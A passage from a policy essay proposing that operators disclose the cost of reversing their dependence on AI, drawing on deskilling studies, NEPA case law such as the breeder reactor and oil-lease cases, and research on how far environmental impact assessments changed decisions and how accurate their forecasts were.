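The paper also simulates a rule that people must do 20% of their tasks without AI, about one day a week. With AI capability at 0.90, the rule raises people's long-run capability by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, so they still lose more than two thirds of full skill. In these simulations, people must do 40% of their tasks without AI for their capability to exceed one half.

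The paper calls the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis", and there are good reasons to treat it as one. It sets the forgetting rate in each field from a single before-and-after comparison, which any curve with one adjustable number would fit. It measures AI capability mostly with exams and coding tests, on which GPT-4 scored about 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in 2025. If those scores carried over to real work, professions that rely heavily on AI should by now be heading for a collapse in skill. No study described below found a loss close to that size, although most lasted only months or less.

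The model's recovery times are also inconsistent. In the supplement, climbing from zero to half of full skill takes about 2,000 time units, but the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 for the same value of $\varepsilon$. Solving the learning equation with the paper's baseline values gives about 92. The larger figure seems to come from assuming that relearning never speeds up. With the same values and every task delegated, falling from half of full skill to 1% takes about 130 units, so the equation does not support the paper's warning that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

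The general idea that practice preserves skill, and that a little practice may not be enough, still holds. The 20% figure is a reasonable starting point for an experiment, but an operator shouldn't treat it as a safe level.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, and the model's forgetting rate for medicine is based on it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.

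That drop is large for such a short time, perhaps too large to be skill loss alone. The study was not randomised, so the season or the mix of patients may explain part of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. Patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

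Randomised experiments give stronger evidence about cause but cover much shorter periods and simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on mathematics or reading problems. Those given AI help did better at first, then much worse once the researchers took it away. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these do not establish lasting skill loss, and cites another experiment that found no later decline.

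How people use the AI also seems to matter. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17% worse on a later exam than students who had never used AI, but those who used a tutor designed to make them think did no worse. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that later performance depended less on how often people asked for help than on how much reasoning they did themselves.

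Most of these experiments measured whether people learn a skill, whereas the colonoscopy study measured whether experts lose one. A fallback can fail for either reason. In the first years after deployment, the dispatch service relies on veterans whose skills are fading. By year eight, it may rely on people who trained alongside the AI and have never run a night shift without it. The student experiments are probably the better guide to how those people would perform.

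A dependence statement has to cover the case in which AI tools become unavailable, where regaining a skill that nobody has needed for twenty years is a large part of the reversal cost. Some doctors think the worry about lost skills will pass. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to. He may well be right about surgery, but his argument assumes that the new tools stay available.

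An operator can get a better estimate by measuring its own staff's loss of skill than by borrowing the rate found among Polish endoscopists. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a suitable definition of deskilling, under which people have lost skill if, once the AI is gone, they make worse decisions than they would have if they had never used it. Nobody can directly observe how people who have used the AI would have decided without that experience. But a dispatch service could test its staff before deployment, keep a randomly chosen group working without the AI, and compare the two groups every year.

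The dispatch example shows the most that such testing and practice could be worth. If the dispatchers' skills fade until reversal costs about 37 even with the fallback, the service does no better by keeping them than by dismissing them. It could therefore spend up to 8 more on shifts without AI, if those shifts held the cost of reversal at 10.

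## What came of the duty to report irreversible commitments?

Dismissing an ambulance service's dispatchers is expensive to undo, so the service should know the cost first. NEPA has required federal agencies to report something similar since 1970. Section 102(2)(C)(v), the last of five items required in an impact statement, originally covered "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the proposed action would involve, as reproduced in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The clause concerns only the contents of a statement, but its main effect was on when agencies had to write one, because judges used the phrase to decide how long an agency could wait.

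### From a finding to a list

Congress considered a stronger version. The bill in the Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969) would have required the responsible official to find that any irreversible commitments "are warranted". The final text, in the U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on NEPA*, replaced that finding with a "detailed statement" of the commitments. An official can list commitments without knowing how large they are, but would need at least a rough idea of their size to call them warranted, and opponents could dispute that judgment. Agencies might have turned "warranted" into a stock phrase too.

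Congress narrowed the clause in 2023. The U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), which gives the law as of July 2025, limits it to commitments of "Federal resources" in a "proposed agency action". If a federal permit lets a company flood private farmland, the agency can argue that it no longer has to list the farmland as a commitment, although it must still describe the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects elsewhere in the statement. A dependence statement with the same limit would leave out most of what it is meant to report, because a private hospital's nurses and a city's dispatchers are not federal resources.

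Agencies usually treat "irreversible" and "irretrievable" as two kinds of loss. In the U.S. Forest Service's *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*, a commitment is irreversible if it uses up something nonrenewable, such as minerals, or degrades something that takes a very long time to recover, such as soil. It is irretrievable if it means giving up an opportunity, including production that never happens and money the agency spends. The Federal Aviation Administration gives the example of farmland temporarily used for something else. The crops not grown in the meantime are lost for good, but farming can resume, so the loss is irretrievable but not irreversible.

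The distinction applies fairly well to AI. While an AI assigns ambulances, human dispatchers miss practice that they can't get back, which is an irretrievable loss. If the last person able to train new dispatchers retires, the loss is closer to irreversible.

But agencies define "irreversible" differently. In one of its statements, the Bureau of Land Management also counts a loss as irreversible if renewing the resource would take longer than the project's useful life or come "at exorbitant expense". This definition is the nearest to reversal cost, because calling an expense exorbitant requires some idea of its size. It also shows why the yes-or-no category fits AI poorly. An operator with enough money and time can undo nearly any AI installation, so the useful information is how much of each it would need.

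### The breeder reactor case

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, which converts the common form of uranium into plutonium, making new fuel as it runs. The AEC accepted that it had to write an impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, but resisted writing one for the programme as a whole. It argued at various points that NEPA did not require one and that it was too early to write one. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that publicises scientific information on social issues, sued.

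The trial judge found it especially difficult to decide when an impact statement became due. He told the institute's lawyer that nobody needed one when physics had got only as far as E = mc², and that one would be long overdue by the time a thousand breeder reactors were running. He ruled for the AEC because the programme was still at the research stage.

The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1973), in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, reasoned that new technologies usually come from massive investments in research, and that once a technology is commercially ready, the investment "acts to compel" its use. Research spending changes which options exist later, so his argument holds even if money already spent is no reason to spend more. A finished reactor design can win even a fair comparison because it only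 needs building, while a neglected rival may need another decade of research. The AEC admitted that its commitment had slowed work on other breeder designs. Wright added in a footnote that government sponsorship creates vested interests, and that an agency with a mandate to develop nuclear technology may play down its risks.

Wright described the timing problem in nearly the terms that Collingridge would use seven years later. An early statement would contain only "uninformative generalities". A late one would be thorough and accurate, but by then the agency would have spent the money and lost the alternatives. He proposed that agencies weigh four questions:

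- How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
- How much is already known about its effects and about the alternatives?
- How far is the programme making irretrievable commitments and closing off options as it goes?
- How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

The agency would answer these questions itself, perhaps every year, and give written reasons whenever it decided it was too early for a statement.

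Wright thought the breeder programme was ready for an impact statement on all four counts. Its federal funding had risen from $90.3 million in fiscal 1971 to $130 million in fiscal 1972, and the AEC expected to spend more than $2 billion in all. The AEC said that describing the environmental effects would require a crystal ball, but it had already published a cost-benefit analysis that ran past 2000 and did not quantify environmental costs. It also conceded in court that the country would have some 600,000 cubic feet of concentrated radioactive waste by 2000, a figure it had left out of the impact statement for its first demonstration plant. Wright concluded that if the AEC's forecasts were good enough to persuade Congress to pay for the reactors, similar forecasts were good enough to plan how to limit the damage.

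That reply would work well against an operator that claims its future dependence on an AI is unknowable. If the business case for the AI includes ten years of saved salaries, the operator has already forecast how many fewer people it will employ. It can put the same forecast in a dependence statement.

*Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973) noted that earlier lawsuits had largely concerned individual projects, while this one applied NEPA to the earliest phases of a programme. Wright declared only that the AEC had to prepare an environmental impact statement. The ruling did not stop the programme, nor had the institute asked for that.

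The AEC's cost-benefit analysis had projected 49 breeder plants in the 1980s and another 453 in the 1990s, but Congress ended funding for the demonstration plant in 1983, and American utilities never built a fleet of breeders. The phrase "acts to compel" was therefore too strong, at least for this technology. One plausible reason is that no utility yet relied on breeders for its electricity, so Congress could abandon them without cutting off anyone's power. A country may find it easier to abandon a technology it has only spent money developing than one that millions of people use.

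### The Supreme Court's narrower rule

Wright's four questions did not last long as a legal test. The same appeals court applied a nearly identical list to coal mining in the Northern Great Plains, where federal agencies were approving leases and mines one at a time. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the list, including the question about irretrievable commitments, because the statute "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors". An agency must have its final statement ready when it recommends or reports on a proposal for federal action. No agency had proposed a plan for developing the region, so the Court saw nothing for a regional statement to analyse.

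The Court accepted that the government's new national coal-leasing programme needed a statement because it was a coherent plan. By that standard the breeder programme would probably have needed one too, because the AEC had published a ten-volume plan and asked Congress for money every year. The duty does not cover cases where many separate decisions add up to something that nobody proposed.

Dependence on AI often forms in this way. A hospital might buy a tool for writing notes, then one for scheduling, then one for sorting emergency patients, without proposing to become dependent on AI. Under the rule in *Kleppe*, it might have to file a statement for each purchase but none for the combination, even though the combination would account for most of the shutdown cost. A duty that begins with a proposal does little to solve this problem. The Senate committee had complained in 1969 that important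 environmental decisions were being made "in small but steady increments", so the act's sponsors knew about it.

### Leases and the power to say no

The idea of commitment survived in a simpler form in disputes over oil and gas leases. Selling a lease disturbs no land, and many leaseholders never drill. The government therefore argued that it could sell leases first and study the effects later, when a company submitted a plan for a particular site.

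The Forest Service found that drilling leases in national forest in Idaho and Wyoming would have no significant impact, partly because few leases lead to active exploration. In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), Judge George MacKinnon rejected that finding for about 28,000 acres where the leases let the government impose "reasonable" conditions on drilling but not refuse it. He reasoned that the government had irrevocably committed itself to allowing some drilling and road-building when it issued those leases, so it had to assess the effects before issuing them. An AI operator could similarly argue that most trials probably never become critical to anything. On MacKinnon's reasoning, the operator's guess about whether a trial will become critical matters less than whether the operator can still prevent that.

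He let the government either write a full statement before selling the leases or postpone it. To postpone it, the government had to keep the power to forbid all surface activity until it had studied a specific plan, and to refuse the plan if the harm was unacceptable. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's argument about the wild valley. An agency that expects to learn more can wait, as long as it can still act on what it learns.

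Judge William Norris (1988), in *Conner v. Burford*, applied the same rule to more than 700 leases on about 1.35 million acres of national forest in Montana. Some leases, or parts of leases, barred the holder from using the surface without further approval. He compared such a lease to a right of first refusal and held that the government could sell it without an impact statement. The other leases gave up the government's power to refuse surface use, and he held that selling them without a statement broke the law. He answered the objection that oil exploration is too uncertain to assess in advance by saying that the government was asking to "approve now and ask questions later".

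Norris also explained that every impact statement has to consider taking no action, and that this comparison serves no purpose if the agency has already sold the right to act. He therefore barred the government from allowing any surface-disturbing activity on the leases until it had done the studies. Those studies had to ignore the commitments the government had already made by selling leases without keeping the power to refuse that activity. Otherwise the agencies could have used their own premature decision as a reason to go ahead. If a dependence statement came late, a regulator could likewise refuse to let an operator that had already dismissed its staff count their absence as a reason to keep the AI.

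Courts kept using the test in later cases. In *Friends of Southeast's Future v. Morrison* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1998), the court considered whether a tentative schedule for selling timber in Alaska left the government with an absolute right to prevent the use of the resources. It held that the schedule was not an irreversible commitment, so the Forest Service did not yet have to prepare a statement. A judge can apply a test like this by reading a contract, which is probably one reason it outlasted Wright's four questions.

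A National Academies committee wanted to go further and have every onshore oil and gas lease allow the government to prohibit more activity, even after selling the lease, if serious harm was likely and the benefits of stopping outweighed the costs. The leaseholder would recover its direct costs of obtaining and developing the lease. Both sides would know in advance who would pay and for what, though stopping would still not be cheap.

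### Why the reactor is the closer precedent

The lease cases provide the clearer rule, but they concern a different kind of commitment from dependence on AI. The government lost control of the forest by signing a document that plainly showed what it had given up. An operator that installs an AI usually signs away no such control. If its contract lets it stop using the system at any time, it has made no commitment under the lease test. Stopping can still take a long time. The Pentagon was legally free to change suppliers in 2026, but it took about seven months to remove Claude.

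Congress could have stopped funding the reactor programme in any year, as it eventually did with the demonstration plant. Wright still counted the spending as a commitment because each year of it left the alternatives further behind. A firm that decommissions its old payment-monitoring engine after installing a machine-learning model is in a similar position, because it keeps the legal right to switch the model off but loses the means to manage without it.

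Judge Clifford Wallace dissented in part in *Conner*, on the endangered species issue. He accused the majority of assuming that an agency would give in to pressure from leaseholders who had already spent heavily. He thought the agency would follow the law and that the companies had accepted the risk. He may have been right about oil companies, whose losses are mostly their own, but the pressure is harder to resist when the loss would fall on patients or emergency callers.

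The reactor precedent also has limits. Wright was writing about research, before the public had any breeder reactors to depend on, whereas much of the dependence on an AI forms after it goes into service. His case also involved a single agency with a published plan, but thousands of hospitals and banks can come to rely on the same few models without any such plan.

The two lines of cases together give a better test for AI than either does alone. Under the lease cases, the statement is due before the decision-maker loses the power to say no, and the reactor case shows how that power can be lost without a signature. For the ambulance service, the statement would then be due before the dispatchers are dismissed. That might happen two years after the AI is installed, so a statement written only at installation could miss it.

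### What agencies write under the heading

The clause worked as a test of timing because a court could ask whether an agency still had a choice. It is weak as a measurement because its wording does not require a figure. A few impact statements show what agencies have written in response.

The Federal Railroad Administration says in its *Tier 1 Final Environmental Impact Statement* that it evaluated irreversible and irretrievable commitments "qualitatively", and that it made no changes to the discussion between the draft and the final version. It has a reasonable excuse, because a "Tier 1" statement covers a large programme at a broad level of detail, and many of the quantities may not have been knowable yet. But an agency also has the most freedom to choose differently at this stage, so it faces the same dilemma that Wright described.

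The *Coyote Business Park EIS* lists the site, the buildings and the energy needed to build and run them as irreversible commitments, a list general enough to fit almost any construction project. It is more specific about irretrievable losses, which include the crops that farmers would no longer grow where the facilities stood. A military statement, *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*, uses similarly general language about energy and minerals that nobody can replace "within a reasonable time frame". The length of that time frame would matter a great deal for a hospital, which can do without some systems for a month and others for only a few minutes.

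The Forest Service's definition is the closest to something an agency could calculate. It treats an irretrievable commitment as a difference between alternatives, as when one plan yields less timber than another, so an agency can estimate both yields and subtract. A dependence statement could likewise compare the cost of reversal with and without a fallback. In the invented dispatch example, that cost was 10 with a fallback and 70 without one.

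These few statements show that agencies have used different definitions and that at least one chose not to quantify, so a reader could not safely compare commitments across statements. They are not a random sample, so they can't establish how often agencies give quantities or whether any agency has estimated the cost of undoing a project. Answering those questions would require sampling statements from several agencies and decades and counting how many include each kind of figure.

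The definitions also focus on what a project uses up rather than what it would cost to reverse. If the ambulance service wrote its dependence statement in this style, it could truthfully report that the AI would irretrievably commit electricity, licence fees and several months of staff time, without mentioning the 70 million dollars it would cost to bring back human dispatchers.

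## Did environmental impact assessment change decisions?

A vague list of irreversible commitments would matter less if the rest of the impact statement led officials to refuse or improve bad projects. Researchers have mostly studied whether it does by asking the people involved. In *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) gathered twelve such studies of environmental impact assessment, seven of them British. They concluded that assessment usually has a moderate influence, rarely deciding whether a project goes ahead but often changing some of the details.

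### Approvals

The most informative of the twelve is Chris Wood and Carys Jones's 1997 study of 40 British planning decisions. They read the documents and interviewed planning officers, developers and consultants. In 35% of cases the officer said that the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on the recommendation. But officers thought only one decision (3%) would have gone the other way without it. In 47% of cases they thought the assessment had made no difference. In the other 50% they thought the decision would have been the same but saw other benefits, such as information for setting conditions on the project.

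The 3% figure is the better guide because it comes from a question about a specific outcome. An officer can feel influenced by a report that supports what they would have decided anyway. Other surveys of British officials asked only about help or influence in general. In 1994, Nelson asked officials about 30 decisions, and they said the assessment had given them much help in 23% of cases and some help in 60%. When Gwilliam surveyed 58 planning officers in 2002, 28% said that assessment had a large influence and 67% thought it should.

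The low figure may partly reflect the powers British planners already had. They asked developers for more information in 68% of Wood and Jones's cases, even when they had the assessment. Christensen, Kørnøv and Nielsen (2005), in *EIA as Regulation*, similarly concluded that assessment in Denmark did not seem to cover more than the existing planning and environmental rules. If no regulator currently asks operators about their dependence on AI, a dependence statement would add more new information than these assessments did. That information may have less effect, though, if no regulator can refuse the deployment.

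Some jurisdictions reject projects after assessing them. Of 14 jurisdictions that answered a Dutch survey in 1996, eight said they rejected up to 20% of assessed projects and six said they rejected none. *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) describes a planned dam on Taiwan's Liwu River that would have destroyed a treasured landscape. The first assessment gave the lost scenery a numerical score, which opponents ridiculed. After a second, independent assessment and a review of the dam's economics, the project stopped and the area became a national park. The economic findings may have mattered as much as the environmental ones.

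### Changes to the design

Assessment changes projects much more often than it stops them. About two thirds of the projects Wood and Jones studied changed before or after the developer published the impact report. In the Netherlands, ten Heuvelhof and Nauta collected more than 600 telephone questionnaires about 100 projects and reported that assessment had a clear impact on 79% of the projects. The design changed in 52%, and in the other 27% the assessment seems to have affected only people's opinions. After accounting for cost and delay, the assessment brought a large or reasonable net benefit in 40% of cases, a small one in 30% and none in 30%.

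Many of the changes were small. Kobus and Lee, who read 22 British impact reports and received 19 questionnaires, found major changes in 11% of cases and minor ones in 47%. Lee and colleagues later enlarged that sample to 47 projects and found changes in 51%. A study of 18 projects in Britain, Germany and Spain found changes in nearly all of them. Researchers rated most of the British changes as major and most of the Spanish ones as minor, but each country had different raters, which may explain the difference. Cashmore and colleagues describe the usual result as "fine tuning", with little effect on matters such as location.

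Ortolano and Shepherd attribute this mainly to timing. Developers often start the assessment after they have made the important decisions, and sometimes after construction has begun. This is rational for developers, because money spent on a study is wasted if the project is never funded. But by the time the assessment starts, the main alternatives have been ruled out. An agency that has decided to control floods with dams will no longer consider flood-proofing houses or keeping them off the floodplain, so assessors can only suggest ways to make the dams less harmful.

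An AI operator would have the same reason to delay its statement. A hospital is unlikely to study its dependence on three rival systems when it will buy only one. If it writes the statement after signing the contract, it will have lost most of its power to negotiate better exit terms, though it can still decide how many staff to keep.

However, the small changes to a project that a dependence statement might prompt could still be quite valuable. In the invented dispatch example, the ambulance service adopted the AI and benefited from keeping its human dispatchers. Environmental assessments do produce this kind of change, in which a project goes ahead with modifications. But keeping dispatchers is less durable than most modifications, because the service has to pay them every year and any new manager can cut them, whereas a noise barrier stays up once it is built.

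### Irreversible harm

Sadler's *International Study of the Effectiveness of Environmental Assessment* (1996) collected 324 questionnaires from people involved in assessment in several countries. Of the respondents, 23% said assessment was very influential on decisions overall, 46% said it was moderately influential, 25% said it was marginally influential, and 2% said it had no influence.

| Result of assessment | Always | Often | Sometimes | Seldom | Never |
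|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-informed decisions | 28% | 42% | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| Less damage than without assessment | 16% | 38% | 38% | 6% | 1% |
| Impacts as low as reasonably practical | 5% | 28% | 44% | 19% | 2% |
| Irreversible changes avoided | 3% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| Development on a sustainable basis | 4% | 15% | 39% | 31% | 9% |

Only 18% of respondents thought that assessment always or often avoided irreversible changes, while 54% thought it prevented damage in general that often. A likely reason is that irreversible harm tends to come from a project's existence or location, as when a dam floods a valley, and assessment has little effect on either. The question was also ambiguous, because someone who answered "sometimes" may have meant that assessment often fails to avoid irreversible changes, or only that few projects threaten them.

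The result is still discouraging for a policy meant to keep AI reversible. A dependence statement might do somewhat better, because installing an AI, unlike building a dam, need not be irreversible.

### How reliable the answers are

Nearly all of these figures are opinions, and many come from people who earn their living from assessment. Sadler's respondents included 170 members of the profession's international association. Cashmore and colleagues quote a sceptic, Emmelin, on the field's usual finding that assessment works and needs more resources: "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" Practitioners still have an incentive to defend assessment. The introduction to IEMA's *International Best Practice in Impact Assessment* (2024), a journal issue from a British professional body, says it is important for practitioners to "clearly advocate for the benefits" while governments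 are trying to simplify the process.

A small Dutch study suggests that estimates of effectiveness depend heavily on the method used. In 1994 two ministries reviewed ten assessments and judged their effectiveness in three ways. From the documents alone, the reviewers found an effect in two cases. When they also reconstructed how each case had unfolded, they found an effect in four, and when they relied on participants' accounts, in six. The participants may have known of effects that the files did not record, or they may have overstated the assessment's influence. Wood and Jones similarly found that officers who credited the assessment with more than marginal influence did not mention it in their summary reports.

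Answers also depend on who is asked. When Britain's Department of the Environment interviewed 15 planning officers in 1996, 80% said that assessment had at least some influence. Of the 22 consultees it interviewed, only 37% agreed, and another 36% did not know. In a study of ten public inquiries, the planning inspectors said they had given the assessment at least some weight every time, but that its findings had not led to changes in any of the projects before or during the inquiry.

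None of the twelve studies compared projects that were assessed with similar projects that were not. This comparison is hard because exempt projects are usually smaller or less harmful. A researcher could compare projects just above and just below the size at which assessment becomes mandatory, but if developers shrink their projects to stay below that size, the requirement has affected the comparison group too.

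American researchers have produced firmer evidence by tracking what agencies wrote. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, studied impact statements for oil and gas projects in the Mountain West. Most of the reduction in impacts came between the draft and the final statement, and little came between the final statement and the decision. Statements that considered more alternatives achieved larger reductions. Other laws and changing economics explained some of the improvement, but Ruple and Capone judged that they did not explain all of it.

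*NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction* (Ruple and Capone, 2017) examined 16 environmental impact statements for federal land plans in four western states. The new plans placed significantly more protective conditions on how companies could use the land's surface, without a statistically significant change in jobs or the pace of drilling.

This evidence is better than opinion because anyone can compare two versions of a document, but it doesn't isolate the effect of assessment. An agency that expects criticism can publish a harsher draft than it intends to carry out, then take credit for softening it. Controversial projects probably attract more alternatives and more pressure to cut the damage. With only 16 statements, an effect on jobs would have to be fairly large to be statistically significant.

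If the improvement happens between the draft and final statements, the recent American rules that make publishing a draft voluntary may remove the most useful stage. An operator that published only a final dependence statement would also have little reason to change anything in response to readers.

In a later review, *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)*, Retief, Bond and colleagues (2026) count more than 190 countries with some form of assessment law, but still list poor follow-up and political interference among the weaknesses. Part of the difficulty is that people want different things from assessment. Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*, found that business interests in Brazil called it ineffective because it took time and money, and activists because it did not protect the environment.

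### Specialists inside the organisation

Some of the effect may come from the people an agency hires to write its statements. Serge Taylor made this argument in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. In Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, the law professor Eric Biber explains that an agency full of civil engineers must hire fisheries scientists when it has to study a dam's effect on fish. Those scientists probably care about fish and will bring that concern to internal discussions.

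Ortolano and Shepherd, drawing partly on Taylor, report that more than 35 offices of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal dams and waterways, set up environmental units during the 1970s. The Corps hired several hundred environmental professionals, many of them mainly to produce impact statements. Some learned how to influence the engineers and used office politics to change or derail damaging proposals. It is unclear how many proposals they stopped, and public opposition would also have pushed the Corps to change or drop such proposals.

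The Forest Service also changed. Ackerman (1990), in *Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service*, recalls that most of its professional staff were foresters until about 1970, but that twenty years later it also employed wildlife biologists, archaeologists and sociologists. Ackerman, who had worked there for ten years, thought NEPA was one cause but found its effect hard to separate from that of a 1976 law on forest planning. He also writes that managers often sold timber in roadless areas without the required analysis, despite internal dissent, and hoped nobody would appeal. If someone did appeal, they withdrew the sale because they expected to lose in court. The specialists' advice seems to have had more influence when an outsider could enforce it.

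Hydro-Québec, a Canadian power company, is closer to the kind of operator that would write a dependence statement. In the late 1970s its environmental unit mostly wrote reports on projects that other departments had already planned. The company then met strong resistance to its huge hydroelectric schemes. By the early 1990s it had a vice-presidency for the environment and carried out assessments alongside its other planning. The change took more than a decade, so a regulator should not expect a new disclosure duty to transform a hospital or a bank within a few years.

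For this to work with AI, the people who write the dependence statement need to work inside the firm and have a say in the project. A bank's model reviewers could probably do this. A consultant who delivers the document and leaves won't be at the next budget meeting to argue for keeping the fallback. But many operators would find it easier to hire a consultant, because an industry would soon grow to meet the demand. By the early 2000s, Britain had 280 consultancies with expertise in environmental assessment.

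Assessments can also turn up facts that nobody had looked for. Cashmore, Bond and Cobb (2007), in *The Contribution of Environmental Assessment to Sustainable Development*, followed three English projects and interviewed 29 people. Surveys for an offshore wind farm showed that the regional population of the common scoter, a sea duck, was about 100 times larger than previously thought. At another site, where old mines needed filling, residents learned that they lived near internationally important bat colonies but mostly saw the bats as an obstacle. Cashmore and colleagues deliberately chose well-resourced assessments, so an average one probably reveals less.

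An AI inventory could reveal similar surprises, such as a forgotten script that sends the model's output to the pharmacy. The manager who learns of the script may still decide that removing it is too much trouble.

### Changing a project to avoid the full statement

The burden of writing an impact statement can itself be useful. Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, calls the full statement a "penalty default", an outcome unpleasant enough that agencies will reduce a project's harm to escape it. An agency that can promise measures that bring the expected impacts below the threshold of significance can issue a finding of no significant impact and skip the full statement. A road agency might, for example, move a route away from a wetland to avoid years of paperwork. A study of finished statements would miss such improvements, because these projects never get a full statement.

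Denmark's experience suggests that this effect extends beyond the United States. Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv concluded in *EIA screening in Denmark* (2005) that the screening stage works as a form of regulation and can bring environmental benefits cost-effectively.

The weakness is that an agency can avoid a full impact statement by promising to reduce the impacts. Karkkainen points out that NEPA does not require anyone to check later whether the impacts stayed low. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) adds that agencies do not always carry out the promised measures, and that the public may never see the results of any monitoring. Rawlins (2007), in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI*, argues that the practice has degraded NEPA and the protection it offers. She and Karkkainen could both be right, since the practice can improve a project and still hide its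 eventual effects.

This route looks well suited to AI. Suppose the law required a full dependence statement only from operators that could not restore their service within four hours of switching off the AI. An ambulance service could avoid the full statement by keeping enough trained dispatchers to meet that limit, which is what the policy is meant to encourage. It should have to prove this with a reversal test and repeat the test regularly, because otherwise it could promise a fallback and dismiss the dispatchers two years later.

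Someone other than the operator would also have to decide who falls below the threshold. Between 1975 and 1985, Australia's federal government left that decision to the minister proposing the project. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, the result was fewer than ten impact statements a year, covering 4% of the proposals considered significant. They also describe a highway in Rio de Janeiro that escaped assessment under political pressure, partly because the authorities wanted it ready for the United Nations' 1992 conference on the environment.

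The full statement must also stay burdensome enough that operators want to avoid it, which is an awkward goal for a regulator. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (2026) suggests that recent American changes could dramatically reduce review delays. Faster reviews would help good projects, but they would also give agencies less reason to reduce the harm from bad ones. A short, convenient dependence statement would have the same drawback, because completing it might be cheaper for an operator than paying for a fallback.

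### Projects that nobody proposes

A developer may also drop a damaging idea before filing anything, for fear that it would fail the review. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that an effective assessment system deters unsound proposals in this way, but they are hard to count because ideas dropped this early leave little record. If deterrence is common, the surveys of planning officers understate what assessment achieves, since the officers never saw the worst projects.

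The same fear can stop useful projects. Biber gives the example of forest management that reduces the risk of fire, which an agency might avoid because it could trigger a full impact statement. Ackerman notes that the Forest Service has to manage its land whether or not it approves a new plan, so if it delays a better policy, the old one continues. The Institute for Progress' *How NEPA will tax clean energy* describes an "invisible graveyard" of projects that developers never started because a review might drag on. It puts the median time for a full impact statement at 3.5 years and says that a quarter take more than six. The institute wants to reform the law, and the useful projects that were never started are as hard to count as the bad ones that fear of review prevented.

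A dependence statement could have both effects. A bank might abandon a plan to dismiss its last human fraud investigators rather than publish the cost of reversing it. A hospital might give up an AI that would have caught infections earlier, without its patients ever knowing. The first effect depends on the bank expecting a regulator, an insurer or its customers to react to the figure. The second is more likely if the duty applies to any use of AI in a critical service, however small, because the hospital then cannot reduce the burden by keeping its nurses trained to work without the AI.

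## Did the statements contain forecasts that could be checked?

NEPA asks officials to base their choices partly on predictions, so, as *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* points out, it matters whether the predictions come true. Readers can check a prediction only if some outcome would contradict it. "The project may affect local wildlife" is consistent with any outcome. Anyone can count this kind of boilerplate by going through a statement and asking what would contradict each forecast. The same problem applies to statements about AI, since a bank has little reason to fear publishing the cost of reversing its AI if nobody could ever show that the figure was wrong.

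### The American audit

In the decade after NEPA became law, 75 federal agencies wrote 10,475 impact statements. Paul Culhane, H. P. Friesema and J. A. Beecher examined what had happened to some of the projects, and Culhane described the results in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). They drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29 for fieldwork, covering water projects, public lands, highways, buildings and energy.

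The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a number, another 11% predicted no impact, and 65% were purely verbal. Only one forecast included a numerical probability. Most forecasts included no judgment of how significant the impact would be. When writers did judge significance, they called the impact insignificant about seven times as often as significant.

The team tried to check 239 impacts in the field and found adequate numerical data for 53% of them. Another 44 needed only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the agency had carried out a promised measure. The team judged the remaining 69 from interviews or documents. Culhane sorted the results into four ranks.

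| Match between forecast and outcome | Impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Not contradicted, but mostly vague, obvious or too early to judge | 85 | 36% |
| Partly or unclearly inaccurate | 65 | 27% |
| Inconsistent, or a harmful impact missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

The share of forecasts that held up is 29% if only the top row is counted and 64% if the top two rows are, so the table could be used either to criticize impact statements or to defend them. Culhane deliberately chose the double negative "not inaccurate" to describe the forecasts.

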